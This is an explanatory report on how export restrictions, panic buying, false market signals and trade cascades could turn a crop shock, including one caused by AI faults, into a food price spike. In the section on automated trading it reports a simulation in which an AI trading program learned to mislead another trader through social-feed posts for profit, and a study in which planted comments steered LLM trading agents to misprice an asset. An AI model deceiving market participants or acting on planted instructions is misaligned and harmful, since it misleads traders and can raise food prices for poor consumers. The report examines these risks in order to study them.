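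The agricultural economist Joseph Glauber lists one result on export restrictions since WTO farm negotiations began in 2000, a decision on food aid at the 2022 ministerial conference in Geneva. IISD's *Inside MC14* lists export restrictions among the farming issues for the March 2026 conference in Cameroon. Ministers there could not agree on a draft decision about agriculture, despite a late American compromise proposal (Geneva Watch, 2026), and the meeting closed without any overall declaration (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). The next conference is due in 2028, so an AI failure before then would occur under much the same rules as the shocks of 2008 and 2010.

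### The case for restricting exports

Many governments would refuse to leave their markets open, arguing that their first duty is to their own people. In figures that Giordani and colleagues cite, the poorest tenth of people in Vietnam, a leading rice exporter, spent 75 percent of their income on food. For such a family, a 40 percent rise in the price of rice could mean eating less within days. An export tax takes effect quickly and doesn't require a list of poor households. A country that stays open while others insulate their markets also ends up worse off.

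Economists who oppose restrictions usually recommend paying poor households directly while prices are high. Jensen and Anderson argue that mobile technology has made this possible even in remote places, and that the money spent on import subsidies could help fund it. This is a better policy where a payment system already exists, but a government that has to build one during a crisis may reasonably doubt that the money will arrive in time.

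Restrictions can also fail the people they are meant to protect. Martin, Mamun and colleagues studied more than 70 years of wheat and rice prices in 29 countries and found that insulation had made domestic prices steadier in only a few (*Trade policy and food price volatility*). Once a ban cuts a country off from the world market, news of a poor harvest at home can make prices jump. Martin, Mamun and Minot later concluded that almost all countries end up with less stable prices (*Implications of food trade policy for domestic and international food price volatility*, 2025).

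Governments of poor importing countries also have a duty to their own consumers. According to Third World Network, a 2026 report by the expert panel IPES-Food found that the least developed countries' food import bill rose from $41 billion in 2020 to $59.4 billion in 2024. The panel wants governments to do more to stabilise their own food markets, but if exporters do so by holding grain back, poor importers will pay still more.

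The defence is strongest for a small, poor exporter with little stored grain and no other way to help its people, because its decision hardly affects the world price. It is weaker for India, which influences the rice market and holds large reserves. Even after losing 7.5 million tonnes because of a bad forecast, India could release some of its stored rice at home and keep exporting.

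## How does panic buying drive prices up?

Export restrictions do the most harm when buyers respond by stocking up. The clearest case is the rice crisis of 2008, when the world price tripled in less than four months although the world was not short of rice. *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008*, a USDA report (Childs and Kiawu, 2009), found that the 2007/08 crop was the largest on record. Stocks grew during the season to 18.3 percent of a year's consumption, the highest ratio in four years. Among the major importers, only Bangladesh had an especially tight supply, because floods and a cyclone had damaged its crop.

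### The rice crisis of 2008

*Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton 2009, Center for Global Development) is the fullest account of the crisis. It begins on 9 October 2007, when India banned exports of all rice except basmati, a premium fragrant type. India's wheat harvest had been disappointing, imported wheat was expensive and elections were coming, so the government kept rice at home to make up for the wheat shortfall. Three weeks later it replaced the ban with a minimum export price of $425 a tonne, about $100 more than Pakistan was charging for similar rice. It raised the minimum several times, then reinstated the ban on 1 April 2008. In 2007 India had exported 5.3 million tonnes of non-basmati rice, about a sixth of all the rice traded worldwide.

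Vietnam, another leading exporter, had stopped most new sales in July 2007 after reaching its export quota for the year. It resumed sales for less than three weeks in January 2008, then stopped them again after a cold spell killed young rice plants in the north. The south then had a record harvest, but Vietnam kept the ban until 18 June.

The Philippines was the world's largest rice importer and relied heavily on Vietnam. Its state buyer, the National Food Authority, had ordered 622,000 tonnes from Vietnam for the first quarter of 2008 but received only about half of it. By early February the authority had eight days' supply in its warehouses, against a target of 15. It bought mainly through tenders, announcing how much rice it wanted and inviting sellers to make offers.

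| Philippine purchase | Tonnes sought | Tonnes bought | Average price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2007 | 500,000 | 423,000 | $410 |
| 29 January 2008 | 550,000 | 464,000 | $475 |
| 11 March | 550,000 | 387,000 | $708 |
| 17 April | 500,000 | 364,000 | $1,075 |
| 5 May | 675,000 | None | No sale |
| 18 June, direct deal with Vietnam | 600,000 | 600,000 | $940 |

These prices include shipping, and those for March and April are for the lowest grade, which made up most of each purchase.

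In March the authority accepted all the offers, although they were about $150 above the market price, and promptly announced another tender of almost the same size. When news of the April prices reached Vietnam, local traders rushed to buy, including some who normally dealt in other goods. Rice prices in Ho Chi Minh City doubled in two days. By the end of April the price of high-grade Thai rice, the trade's benchmark, had passed $1,200 a tonne, up from $375 at the start of the year.

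Prices began to fall in May. Only one seller made an offer in the 5 May tender, so the Philippines cancelled it and said it might not buy again until the autumn. Attention then moved to Japan, which held more than 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice that it did not want. A trade agreement required Japan to import American rice and limited its freedom to sell that rice abroad. On 13 May the United States said it would not object if Japan re-exported its stocks, and in June Japan's prime minister promised to release more than 300,000 tonnes. By mid-December the Thai price had fallen to $515.

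Japan never kept that promise. According to the economist Peter Timmer, Japan's finance ministry tried to recover the full cost of the rice, and by then the Philippines could buy more cheaply elsewhere. In *What are grain reserves worth?*, Timmer still credits the announcement with ending the panic.

The announcement probably helped, but there was other good news. On the day of the US announcement, Malaysia bought Thai rice at a price equivalent to about $980 for the benchmark grade, so prices had already come down from their peak. Pakistan confirmed the same day that it had another million tonnes to export. Vietnam then lifted its ban, and farmers in several countries harvested larger crops. Slayton and Timmer had publicly urged governments in May 2008 to release these stocks, so they have some stake in the view that the announcement worked.

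### Why each hoarder has good reason to buy

A food minister who buys too much rice at a high price wastes public money, but buying too little may lead to riots. Haiti's prime minister lost his job over food riots in April 2008. Malaysia planned to increase its reserve from two weeks' supply to three months', and Nigeria planned to import an extra 500,000 tonnes. Malaysia managed to buy only 200,000 tonnes, and Nigeria never imported the extra rice. But sellers who heard about the plans had reason to expect more demand and hold out for higher prices.

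Exporting governments hoarded too. Thailand never restricted exports, and its traders shipped about 3 million tonnes more than usual in the year to September 2008, but the government kept about 2.1 million tonnes in its warehouses throughout the crisis.

Traders and farmers also have a reason to delay selling if they expect the price to rise. In the storage model described earlier, merchants sell after a poor harvest because they expect the next one to bring the price down. *Rice Price Formation in the Short Run and the Long Run* (Timmer, 2009) uses a similar model to explain why they may hold on to their stocks in a panic. Suppose rice costs $700 a tonne and a month's storage costs $10. A trader who thinks the price will be $800 next month expects to gain $90 a tonne by waiting. If traders and farmers take each price rise as a sign of another, they keep grain off the market just when buyers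 most want it.

On 28 March 2008 Thailand's commerce minister told farmers not to hurry to sell, because he expected the price to reach $1,000 by June. The Thai price jumped by $75 that day.

Some sellers held back from selling to avoid losses. Thai exporters had promised to deliver rice at the old prices and then had to buy it at the new ones, and some lost up to $200 a tonne. The major exporters stopped quoting prices in late January and did not resume until 21 May. With the largest exporting country making few sales, nobody could easily tell what rice was worth.

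A household risks little by buying an extra bag of rice, since the family will eat it eventually. In the Philippines, subsidised state rice made stocking up even more attractive. By July 2008 the cheapest state rice cost about half as much as ordinary rice, and people queued for hours in the sun to buy small amounts. Well-connected traders also bought it, rebagged it and resold it at the market price.

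### How small purchases empty the shelves

Imagine a city of one million households that each eat 7 kilograms of rice a week, or 7,000 tonnes in all. Its shops and wholesalers hold 10,000 tonnes, about ten days' supply, and mills deliver another 7,000 tonnes each week.

One week, every household buys an extra week's supply of rice, raising the city's demand to 14,000 tonnes. The shops can meet this from their stocks and the usual delivery, with only 3,000 tonnes left at the end of the week. But if the mills expect higher prices and hold back half their delivery, only 13,500 tonnes are available and the shelves are empty by the weekend. The rice has moved into kitchens and mill warehouses, where other buyers can't get it, even though nobody has eaten more than usual and none has been lost.

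Timmer does a similar calculation for the whole world. If a billion households that each eat a kilogram of rice a day decide to keep one more week's supply, they need an extra 7 million tonnes. That is only about 2 percent of what they eat in a year, but it was a quarter of annual world trade in rice at the time. India would lose 7.5 million tonnes in the severe version of Scenario B, where a wrong monsoon forecast misleads rice farmers, so a panic could nearly double the effect of such a loss.

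The effect on price is harder to estimate. Timmer treats the extra 7 million tonnes of buying as a 25 percent rise in demand on the world market, divides it by combined elasticities of 0.15, and gets a price rise of 167 percent, close to the actual rise. This assumes all the extra demand falls on traded rice. But most households buy rice grown in their own country, and spreading the 7 million tonnes over world consumption gives a price rise of only about 13 percent. The larger figure becomes more realistic as governments block exports and importers try to meet the extra demand with foreign rice.

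### What American checkout records show

The United States is one of the few countries with detailed records of what households bought in 2008. Hansman, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding*, used checkout data from 10,561 food stores and purchase records from about 42,000 households for 2007 to 2009. They compared wholesale rice prices, shelf prices and the amount of rice people bought each week.

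Wholesale prices climbed through early 2008, but shelf prices barely moved until mid-May. In the weeks from 19 April to 10 May, the average store sold over 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks. In the busiest week, sales were more than 65 percent above average. Over the whole period, shoppers bought one to two weeks' worth of extra rice, which suggests Timmer's assumption of one extra week is reasonable. They bought most of it as wholesale prices peaked or just after, so they were reacting to the world price spike and did not start it.

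Shelf prices then rose, so rice was 22 percent cheaper during the rush than afterwards. A shopper who saw the news and expected shops to raise their prices could save money by buying early. When shops are slow to raise prices, this can encourage stockpiling even among people who are not afraid of running out.

Shoppers seem to have had some idea which prices would rise. Sales more than doubled for the 25% of products whose prices later rose the most, but hardly increased for the 25% whose prices rose the least.

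To see how much of the buying this explained, the team first measured how shoppers responded to ordinary promotions. When a price was due to rise by 10 percent at the end of a sale, shoppers bought about 12 percent more. At that rate, a 60 percent increase in a product's sales during the crisis would correspond to an expected price rise of 50 percent.

The team then compared these implied forecasts with what happened. If people had stocked up only to beat accurately predicted price rises, each extra 10 points in the forecast would have matched an extra 10 points in the actual rise, but it matched only 1 to 1.5 points. Hansman and colleagues conclude that saving money was a real motive but that precaution against uncertain prices was a larger one. Imprecise data could make the saving motive look weaker than it was, so they treat their estimate of that motive as a minimum.

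Researchers studying why households hoarded rice in 2008 have changed their explanation more than once. *Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles* (Hong, de Paula and Singh, 2015) stressed fear of shortages, the belief that rising prices would keep rising, and imitation. It found that households bought about 70 percent more rice than usual in April and May 2008, and that Asian American households bought 100 to 150 percent more. Many people bought rice then for the only time in the study, which is hard to explain as precaution. A later version, *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (de Paula, Hansman and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021), rejected both panic and precaution, and attributed the hoarding to shop prices that were slow to adjust.

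The 2021 and 2023 versions report almost the same result from the forecast comparison, slightly more than 1 point in 10. The 2021 version cites this as support for the saving motive because it is above zero, while the 2023 version cites it as evidence of precaution because it is far below 10. The 2023 reading is more convincing because it allows for both motives. The evidence that people bought before shelf prices rose is much stronger than the evidence about why.

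A smaller test from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar result. In about 1,000 stores in the southern United States, rice sales surged in the week of 11 March 2020 and prices rose by roughly 15 percent a week later. The link between buying and later price rises was only about a tenth as strong as in 2008, so other motives, including fear and the need to eat at home, mattered much more.

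Evidence from American supermarkets only partly applies to the places where a food panic would do the most harm. In Ho Chi Minh City, prices doubled in two days, so shoppers had little time to buy at the old price. Fear of further increases probably matters more in a market like that than in an American supermarket.

### Would buyers hoard wheat and maize?

Timmer argues that rice is unusually prone to panic because millions of farmers, small traders and households store it, and nobody knows how much they have. Commercial firms hold most wheat stocks, so analysts can estimate them better, and prices respond more to surprises about the harvest. Futures markets also help, because a flour miller who fears a price rise can buy a futures contract instead of filling a silo.

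World trade in wheat and maize is also larger, so it can absorb more panic buying. The table uses USDA's June 2026 figures to show what would happen if the main users of each crop bought one extra week's supply.

| Crop and buyer | One extra week's supply | Share of annual world exports |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, all users | 10 million tonnes | 16% |
| Maize, for animal feed | 16 million tonnes | 8% |
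| Wheat, all uses except feed | 13 million tonnes | 6% |

By this measure, rice is still the most exposed crop, though less so than in 2008 because countries now trade a larger share of it. For maize, the hoarders to watch would be feed companies, since thin stocks outside China would give them reason to worry. For wheat, the hoarders would more likely be the governments of countries that depend on imports.

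Deep futures markets don't prevent price spikes. The price of wheat rose from $204 a tonne in December 2006 to a peak of $532 in March 2008, before rice peaked. Investors with no use for grain can also move futures prices, although Timmer's preliminary tests showed strong links between financial markets and crop prices only for short periods.

Rice prices were historically more volatile than wheat and maize prices, but Timmer reported in 2014 that they had been steadier since 2009. He attributes this mostly to the larger reserves that Asian governments built after the 2007–08 food price crisis. If he is right, the risk of panic buying depends on how much buyers trust their supplies, and that risk can change within a few years.

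### What calms a panic

Releasing reserves has the best evidence behind it, and the Japanese case suggests that a believable promise to release them can be enough. A trader who expects prices to fall next month has a reason to sell today, even if the new rice has not left port. Japan's offer was believable because the rice existed, storing it was expensive, and the United States had removed the main obstacle to selling it.

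In April 2008 Thailand's government said it would release up to 650,000 tonnes of rice on the domestic market to hold down prices, but it released only 1,500. Ministers also promised not to restrict exports, but other officials had just suggested that the government might, and buyers remained nervous.

Good information about stocks should help for the same reason, but only if governments act as though they believe it. Philippine officials kept announcing that the country had enough rice while issuing one huge tender after another. The president greeted ships carrying imported rice, which made the situation look more serious. Indonesia did better by announcing an export ban shortly before its main harvest. It normally imported a lot of rice and had little to export, but the ban signaled that it would not need foreign rice. Timmer reports that Indonesia saw little of the hoarding that struck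 Vietnam and the Philippines, though this is only one country and the coming harvest may have reassured people anyway.

Better data would also have corrected some false alarms. In late April 2008, traders heard that Brazil had banned all rice exports, but it had only stopped sales from government stocks. Despite India's ban on non-basmati rice exports, about 2 million tonnes still left the country in 2008, some under special agreements with neighbours. Published shipping figures might have calmed buyers who thought India had stopped exporting entirely. But even for wheat, where the data are better, FAO and USDA still disagree about world stocks.

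Large buyers can also calm the market by changing how they buy. In June 2008 the Philippines negotiated quietly with Vietnam and paid $940 a tonne, well below the April price. Prices were already falling, so the new method doesn't account for the whole drop, but it avoided another public contest for scarce offers.

The evidence for purchase limits is weaker. The large American retailers Walmart, Costco and Sam's Club rationed rice in the spring of 2008, and sales returned to normal within weeks. But shelf prices rose at about the same time, and none of these studies separates the effect of the limits from that of the higher prices. Limits do stop a few customers from buying all the available stock, but they may also frighten people. A Philippine newspaper complained that televised queues for state rice gave the impression of a severe shortage.

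Punishing hoarders can make matters worse. When Philippine police raided warehouses in March 2008, many mills reportedly closed because their owners feared that even normal stocks could get them jailed. Hansman and colleagues warn that price caps can encourage stockpiling, because shoppers who expect a cap to end while costs are still high will buy all they can at the capped price. A shop that keeps rice cheap during a panic therefore has good reason to limit how much each customer can buy.

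## Could AI start a price spike without any crop being lost?

Grain prices depend on what buyers and sellers believe about supply, so a false belief can move prices even when harvests are good, as in the rice panic of 2008. In Scenario E, AI-generated reports, faulty estimates or automated traders create or spread the false belief. No AI-made falsehood is known to have caused a spike in the price of a staple crop, but since 2025 false reports have moved cattle, oil and share prices, usually for minutes or hours. A spike lasting months would probably require a government to act on the falsehood before anyone corrected it.

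### False reports of disease, shortages and export bans

On 27 May 2025 someone sent a radio station in north-west Missouri a false press release claiming that screwworm, a parasite that eats cattle alive, had reached the state, according to the Missouri Department of Agriculture's *Investigation into False Missouri New World Screwworm Claim* (2025). The station published the story and brokers repeated it in their market reports, according to The Cattle Range's *‘Malicious Fake News’ about a New World Screwworm Case in Missouri* (2025). Cattle futures fell by almost 2 percent. The station removed the story after about half an hour, and USDA denied it. By the close, futures were down only about 0.5 percent, based on prices in Country Guide's *U.S. livestock* (2025).

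A person could have written that release without AI. AI played a smaller part afterwards, when an AI-generated reference to the story stayed online after the station deleted it.

A false report of a wheat disease or a rice export ban could spread in much the same way:

1. A news outlet, broker or popular account repeats the report.
2. Some traders buy immediately, because if the news is true, the price will have risen by the time they have checked it.
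3. Their buying raises the price, which other traders take as evidence that the report is true.
4. Journalists covering the price rise pass the report on to a larger audience.

Something similar happened in the US stock market on 7 April 2025, when a false headline announced a 90-day pause in new tariffs. According to PolitiFact, CNBC put the claim on screen while covering the market, and Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's coverage. The S&P 500 share index jumped by more than 7 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain once the White House denied the report (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). The denial came about half an hour after the first post.

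Markets react more strongly when traders are already nervous. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a post on the US energy secretary's account wrongly stated that the navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The price of US crude oil fell by as much as 19 percent that day, according to Fortune (2026), and recovered only part of the loss after the post disappeared. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that the secretary blamed a miscommunication in his department.

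Rice traders also have reasons to be nervous. In late November 2026 India was considering a 20 percent duty on exports of broken rice and some premium varieties, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026), so a forged notice of wider restrictions would look believable. Similar forgeries already circulate. In June Bangladesh's government disowned a purchase order for Indian rice that had spread on social media (BSS, *Rice import order from India circulating on social media fake*, 2026). AI makes it easy to produce articles and pictures that support a forgery, so a trader who tries to verify the notice may find false confirmation.

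There is less evidence that fabricated stories can empty shops, and none of the following three cases shows one doing so by itself. *Flood-hit supermarket clip used to stoke fear of fuel crisis panic-buying* (Reinwald, 2026) found that footage passed off as panic buying in April 2026 showed an Australian supermarket cut off by floods. In Ukraine, the supermarket chain ATB limited purchases of cereals, pasta and other basics from 28 August because of real supply problems, and Russian propagandists then invented a fine for photographing empty shelves (Korabelov.info, *A 3,000 fine for photos of empty shelves*, 2026). India's prime minister has blamed rumours for queues for fertiliser, but he was defending his government's record (IANS, *Plan was to create chaos*, 2026).

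### Wrong crop estimates

An error in a trusted crop estimate could do more damage than an anonymous rumour. USDA publishes its main crop reports at a fixed time, and traders compare each number with analysts' predictions. Aitkulova, Balsamo and Seamon (2026), who work for the company that runs the Chicago exchange, studied these reports from 2013 to 2024. When USDA forecast smaller stocks than analysts expected, maize and soybean futures tended to rise within a minute, and the effect was larger by the end of the day. Silveira, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that the US reports also move maize futures in Brazil, more than Brazil's own reports do.

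Prices usually make only a modest move after a crop report. According to USDA NASS's *Price Reactions After USDA Crop Reports* (2026), the cash price of maize in southern Iowa has moved by an average of about 8 cents a bushel in the day after a report, or 2 percent of a $4 bushel.

Some reports cause much larger moves. On 12 January 2026 USDA raised its estimate of the previous autumn's maize crop by 268 million bushels, or 1.6 percent, and reported larger stocks than analysts expected. Maize futures fell by 24¼ cents, or 5.4 percent (Pro Farmer's *Corn dives after USDA’s record production peg* (2026)). Farmers had finished that harvest weeks earlier, so the amount of grain had not changed. Aitkulova and colleagues found that good and bad surprises have roughly equal effects, so wrongly cutting an estimate by the same amount might raise the price by about 5 percent.

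Traders often spot large errors. In August 2022 USDA reported export sales of almost 300 million bushels, but few traders believed it and maize prices fell that day, according to The Seam's *USDA confusion leaves grains in the red*. USDA retracted the figures and blamed problems with a new reporting system in a statement that Pro Farmer published. In July 2026 USDA reported weekly beef export sales at ten times their true level. Traders doubted that number too, but USDA first defended it and took about a week to correct it, according to Farm Policy News' *USDA Revises Beef Export Data, Lowers Sales by 90%* (2026).

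Plausible errors are more dangerous. In September 2015 USDA reported that farmers had been unable to plant 1.6 million acres of maize, when the correct figure was almost 2.4 million. Traders expected a larger crop, so grain futures fell until USDA published the correct data four hours later (Reuters, *USDA probes release of incorrect data that pressured crop prices*, 2015). In 2025 an honest underestimate lasted much longer. USDA raised its figure for planted maize by 1.4 million acres that September (Janzen, *Corn and Soybean Markets Shrug Off Bearish USDA Figures*, 2025) and added another 1.2 million harvested acres the following January.

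If a faulty or corrupted AI model shifted a crop estimate by 1 or 2 percent, analysts might mistake the change for an ordinary revision. Checking it against other forecasts would help less if those forecasts relied on the same data, as many AI weather models do. USDA also has fewer people to catch mistakes, since its statistics service has lost about 37 percent of its staff, according to Farm Policy News. To prevent leaks, the department seals off the room where analysts complete the monthly report, but this does nothing about bad data that arrived earlier.

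An estimate of supply that is too high could cause a spike later. Prices would stay low, so buyers would use more grain and merchants would have less reason to store it. When people discovered the error, stocks would be lower than if the estimate had been accurate, and the price could jump.

### Automated trading

Trading programs can read a number or headline and place an order before a person finishes reading it. Kpler (2025), a commodity data company, describes algorithms that traded on every monthly supply report and weekly export report from USDA. If many programs respond to a false signal in the same way, their orders arrive together and the price jumps. That jump can trigger standing orders, which are instructions traders leave with a broker to buy or sell automatically at a certain price. In the 2015 case, the false acreage data triggered one trader's standing order to get out of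 wheat, and the correction came too late to stop it.

Some newer trading agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to interpret news. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put such agents into a simulated market with a single asset whose true value changed twice. The other traders bought and sold at random. When the AI agents had accurate information, they kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the random traders did.

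The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Unlike these all-AI markets, a real grain market would also include people who had seen the crop.

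More traders do not solve this problem if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of N traders makes errors with variance σ², a measure of their typical size, and the average correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones, as would happen with an average correlation of 0.68. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, even when different companies had made them, so using several suppliers may not help much.

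AI traders could copy each other less than people do and still all buy wheat because of one forged report. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment on herding, which is when traders ignore their own information and copy others. The AI agents followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). This seems more reassuring, but it does not contradict Ross and colleagues, who tested whether agents make the same mistake after reading the same thing.

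A trading program might even create the false signal. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which one program controlled posts on a social feed and learned to mislead another trader, raising its own profit by about 50 percent. The survey also notes that researchers have not tested whether AI agents herd in live markets.

### What usually ends a false spike

Traders who recognise a false price can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price back. In September 2025 maize futures fell by as much as 6 cents in the 15 minutes after a USDA report, then closed 10 cents up on the day. Janzen attributes the reversal to traders thinking the department's figures were out of date, but he notes that such reversals are rare. Betting against a false price is also risky, because the price can keep rising before it falls.

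Physical delivery also limits how far futures prices can drift from the price of real grain. Anyone who still holds a Chicago maize contract when it falls due may have to deliver or accept maize. If a rumour lifts the futures price to $5 a bushel while elevators sell maize for $4.20, a merchant can sell futures, buy the grain and deliver it, as long as the 80-cent difference covers the costs. Delivery is a weaker limit when it is months away or when the rumour has also raised the price of real grain, and it hardly helps with rice, which has no large futures market.

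Exchanges also set a maximum daily price change. Fastmarkets' *Futures hit limits as USDA fails to deliver corn, soybean planting hike* (2021) reports that a surprise in USDA's planting report sent maize futures up by the full 25 cents then allowed. A limit gives people time to check the news, but the rise can continue the next day if they still believe it. These limits do not apply when governments buy rice by tender.

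Official data can end a false spike quickly if they are available. During the US government shutdown of October 2025, USDA stopped publishing crop estimates and export sales at the height of the harvest. One analyst said the market was "just flying blind", according to Farm Policy News' *Gov’t Shutdown Hits Crucial Tools for Farmers, Commodity Traders* (2025). A rumour of a failed American harvest would have been much harder to disprove that month.

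### When a false signal could last

A government can turn a false shortage into a real one by banning exports. Suppose convincing but false reports say that disease has ruined much of India's rice. Importers order extra rice, the price rises, and India bans exports to protect its own shoppers. Two weeks later, field surveys show a normal crop, but by then foreign buyers have lost access to Indian rice, and other exporters may have restricted their own exports in response.

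Withdrawing the original report would not automatically lift the ban. Vietnam kept its 2008 rice ban even after a record harvest. A government that has promised voters cheap rice may wait for world prices to fall before it allows exports again, even though its ban helps keep those prices high.

The danger therefore depends on whether governments can check a claim before they feel they have to act. The times below are rough judgements.

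| False claim | Who could disprove it | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A country has banned exports | That country's government | Hours |
| A cargo or crop is contaminated | Laboratories | Days |
| A major crop has failed | Field surveys and satellite analysts | Days to weeks |
| A crop is 1 or 2 percent smaller than it really is | Statisticians, after the harvest | Months |

A false report of an export ban could cause a sharp spike, but the government concerned can deny it the same day. A small error in an estimate could last for months but would give ministers little reason to panic. A false report of crop failure or contamination could be alarming enough to make a government react and could also take time to disprove.

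### Does speculation keep food prices high?

If speculators can hold prices up for months, a price spike caused by a false signal might last even without government action. Since the 2007-08 crisis, economists have argued about whether speculators can do this. The hedge fund manager Michael Masters told the US Senate in 2008 that investment funds were driving up commodity prices by buying futures and holding them. The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders disputed this, finding little evidence that the funds' purchases predicted later price rises.

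Sceptics point out that a price that is too high should leave grain unsold, because people eat less and farmers grow more. The surplus would add to stocks, so if stocks do not grow, they argue, speculation is probably not keeping the price up.

But the surplus might be too small to detect. With a demand elasticity of −0.05, a wheat price that was 20 percent too high for a whole year would reduce consumption by 1 percent, or about 8 million tonnes. That is about a tenth of the gap between FAO's and USDA's estimates of world wheat stocks. Analysts can track changes in stocks more accurately than their total level, but they could still miss a surplus that size, especially if it lasted only a few months.

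The case for short-lived effects, like those Timmer's preliminary tests found, is stronger. Even accurate news can affect prices only briefly. On 10 November 2026, USDA cut its estimate of US maize yields by more than analysts expected, but the resulting price rise had ended two days later (AgriNews' *Production surprise sparks short-term bullish bump* (2026)). For wheat and maize, a false signal is therefore more likely to cause days or weeks of high prices than a lasting food crisis. Rice is more exposed, because a few governments control much of the trade and could restrict it before the signal was shown to be false.

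## What do simulations of cascading trade restrictions show?

Network simulations model grain trade between countries, so they can show which countries go short when exporters hold grain back. The price estimates so far treat the world as one market and can't show this. Researchers built the simulations to study droughts, wars and pandemics, and none of those below starts with an AI fault.

### How a shortage passes between three countries

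In a network model, each country is a point and each trade flow is a link between two points. The researcher cuts one country's supply and uses a rule to determine how that country and its customers react.

Burkholz and Schweitzer (2019), in *International crop trade networks*, use a simple rule. A country that is short of grain cuts its exports by the amount it lacks, or stops them altogether if it lacks more than it exports. All its customers lose the same percentage of their shipments, and each of them then follows the same rule:

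shortage = normal use − harvest − imports + exports

new exports = old exports − the smaller of the shortage and old exports

The cascade ends when no country that is short has any exports left to cut. Suppose three countries trade wheat, in millions of tonnes:

| Country | Harvest | Imports | Exports | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 20 to B, 10 to C | 70 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 15 to C | 45 |
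| C | 20 | 25 | 0 | 45 |

1. A fault costs A 12 million tonnes. It cuts its exports from 30 million to 18 million, so B loses 8 million and C loses 4 million.
2. B makes up its 8 million by cutting its exports to C from 15 million to 7 million.
3. C has now lost 12 million tonnes, or 27 percent of its normal use, and has no exports to cut.

People in A and B eat as much as before. Two-thirds of C's loss comes through B, which had a normal harvest. The restrictions have moved the world's shortage, but its size is still 12 million tonnes.

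The result depends heavily on what A does. In the table, B passes on its shortage in every case except the third, where each country's exports depend only on its own harvest.

| A's response to losing 12 million tonnes | A's shortage | B's shortage | C's shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts exports just enough to cover the loss | None | None | 12 million (27%) |
| Takes 6 million from storage, then cuts exports | None | None | 6 million (13%) |
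| Cuts exports by 12%, in line with its harvest | 8.4 million (12%) | 2.4 million (5%) | 1.2 million (3%) |
| Bans all exports | None, with 18 million to spare | 5 million (11%) | 25 million (56%) |

With a full export ban, a loss of 12 million tonnes leaves B and C 30 million tonnes short. Restrictions therefore increase the shortage abroad when exporters hold back more than they lost.

### Which countries go short

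Burkholz and Schweitzer applied their rule to trade in maize, rice, soy and wheat among 176 countries from 1992 to 2013. In one set of tests, they gave each country in turn a supply loss equal to a quarter of its production or its normal use, whichever was larger. Rice was especially prone to cascades, and many Asian and African countries were among the most exposed. North Africa suffered when European wheat failed, and other African countries suffered when India or Thailand lost rice. Even a fairly small loss in the United States left Japan short of maize.

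Fosch, Aleta and colleagues (2026), in *Diversification of global food trade partners increased inequalities in the exposure*, tested how this risk changed between 1986 and 2022. They simulated the loss of one country's entire output of a food group and counted how many countries ended up short by more than 1 percent of their normal use. The largest 5 percent of a year's grain cascades each reached at least 4 percent of countries in the 1980s and at least 20 percent in 2022. In 1986 a US failure did far more damage than any other country's, but by 2022 several exporters could cause cascades of similar size.

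Vulnerability rose most in Micronesia, southern Asia and much of Africa. Some of the differences between countries come from the model's rule for dividing export cuts among customers, which makes exporters more likely to cut off those with small economies first. The rule uses the size of the whole economy, not income per person, so it treats Luxembourg as a weaker bidder than India.

A newer model, from Zhu, Rulli and Zhou's *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants of economies' food* (2026), includes stored grain. Each country can use up to a fifth of its stocks before it adjusts its trade, and a country that has lost supply cannot increase its exports to help others. Using 2023 data, the team simulated losses of up to 1 percent of the world crop in major producing countries. Import dependence best predicted which countries lost most, followed by how much a country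 grew per person. Small islands and parts of Africa and the Middle East did worst.

North Korea ranked as the most secure country for all the crops combined because it imports so little. The ranking therefore measures exposure to shocks abroad and is a poor indicator of whether people have enough to eat.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger reserves brought modest benefits, but they tested only a small increase. They raised stocks by 20 percent in the most import-dependent countries and let those countries use only a fifth of their total stocks. A country with 90 days of grain in storage would gain less than four days of usable supply, so the result is weak evidence against building much larger reserves.

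### When importers look for other suppliers

Countries that lose a supplier usually try to buy elsewhere. Baum, Laber and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production*, included this response in a model of 192 countries and 123 farm products. They identified more than 2,300 past shortages and measured how countries changed their trade and production afterwards. Countries mostly bought more from existing suppliers and seldom found new ones. In the simulations, countries follow these past patterns and can also import a similar crop, such as wheat in place of rice.

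The team simulated the loss of India's entire rice crop, first with fixed trade links and then with adaptation. Adaptation reduced the world's total rice loss by only about 1 percent, but it shifted losses toward countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, health and education. Losses fell by 14.2 percent in countries with high scores and rose by 4.8 percent in those with low scores. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 5.8 percent.

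The United Arab Emirates and Djibouti bought at least three-quarters of their rice from India. The Emirates replaced some of it with rice from Vietnam or Thailand. Djibouti found no new supplier and lost 323 kilograms per person, the most of any country. That is more rice than most people eat in a year, so it may include rice that Djibouti would have resold to other countries.

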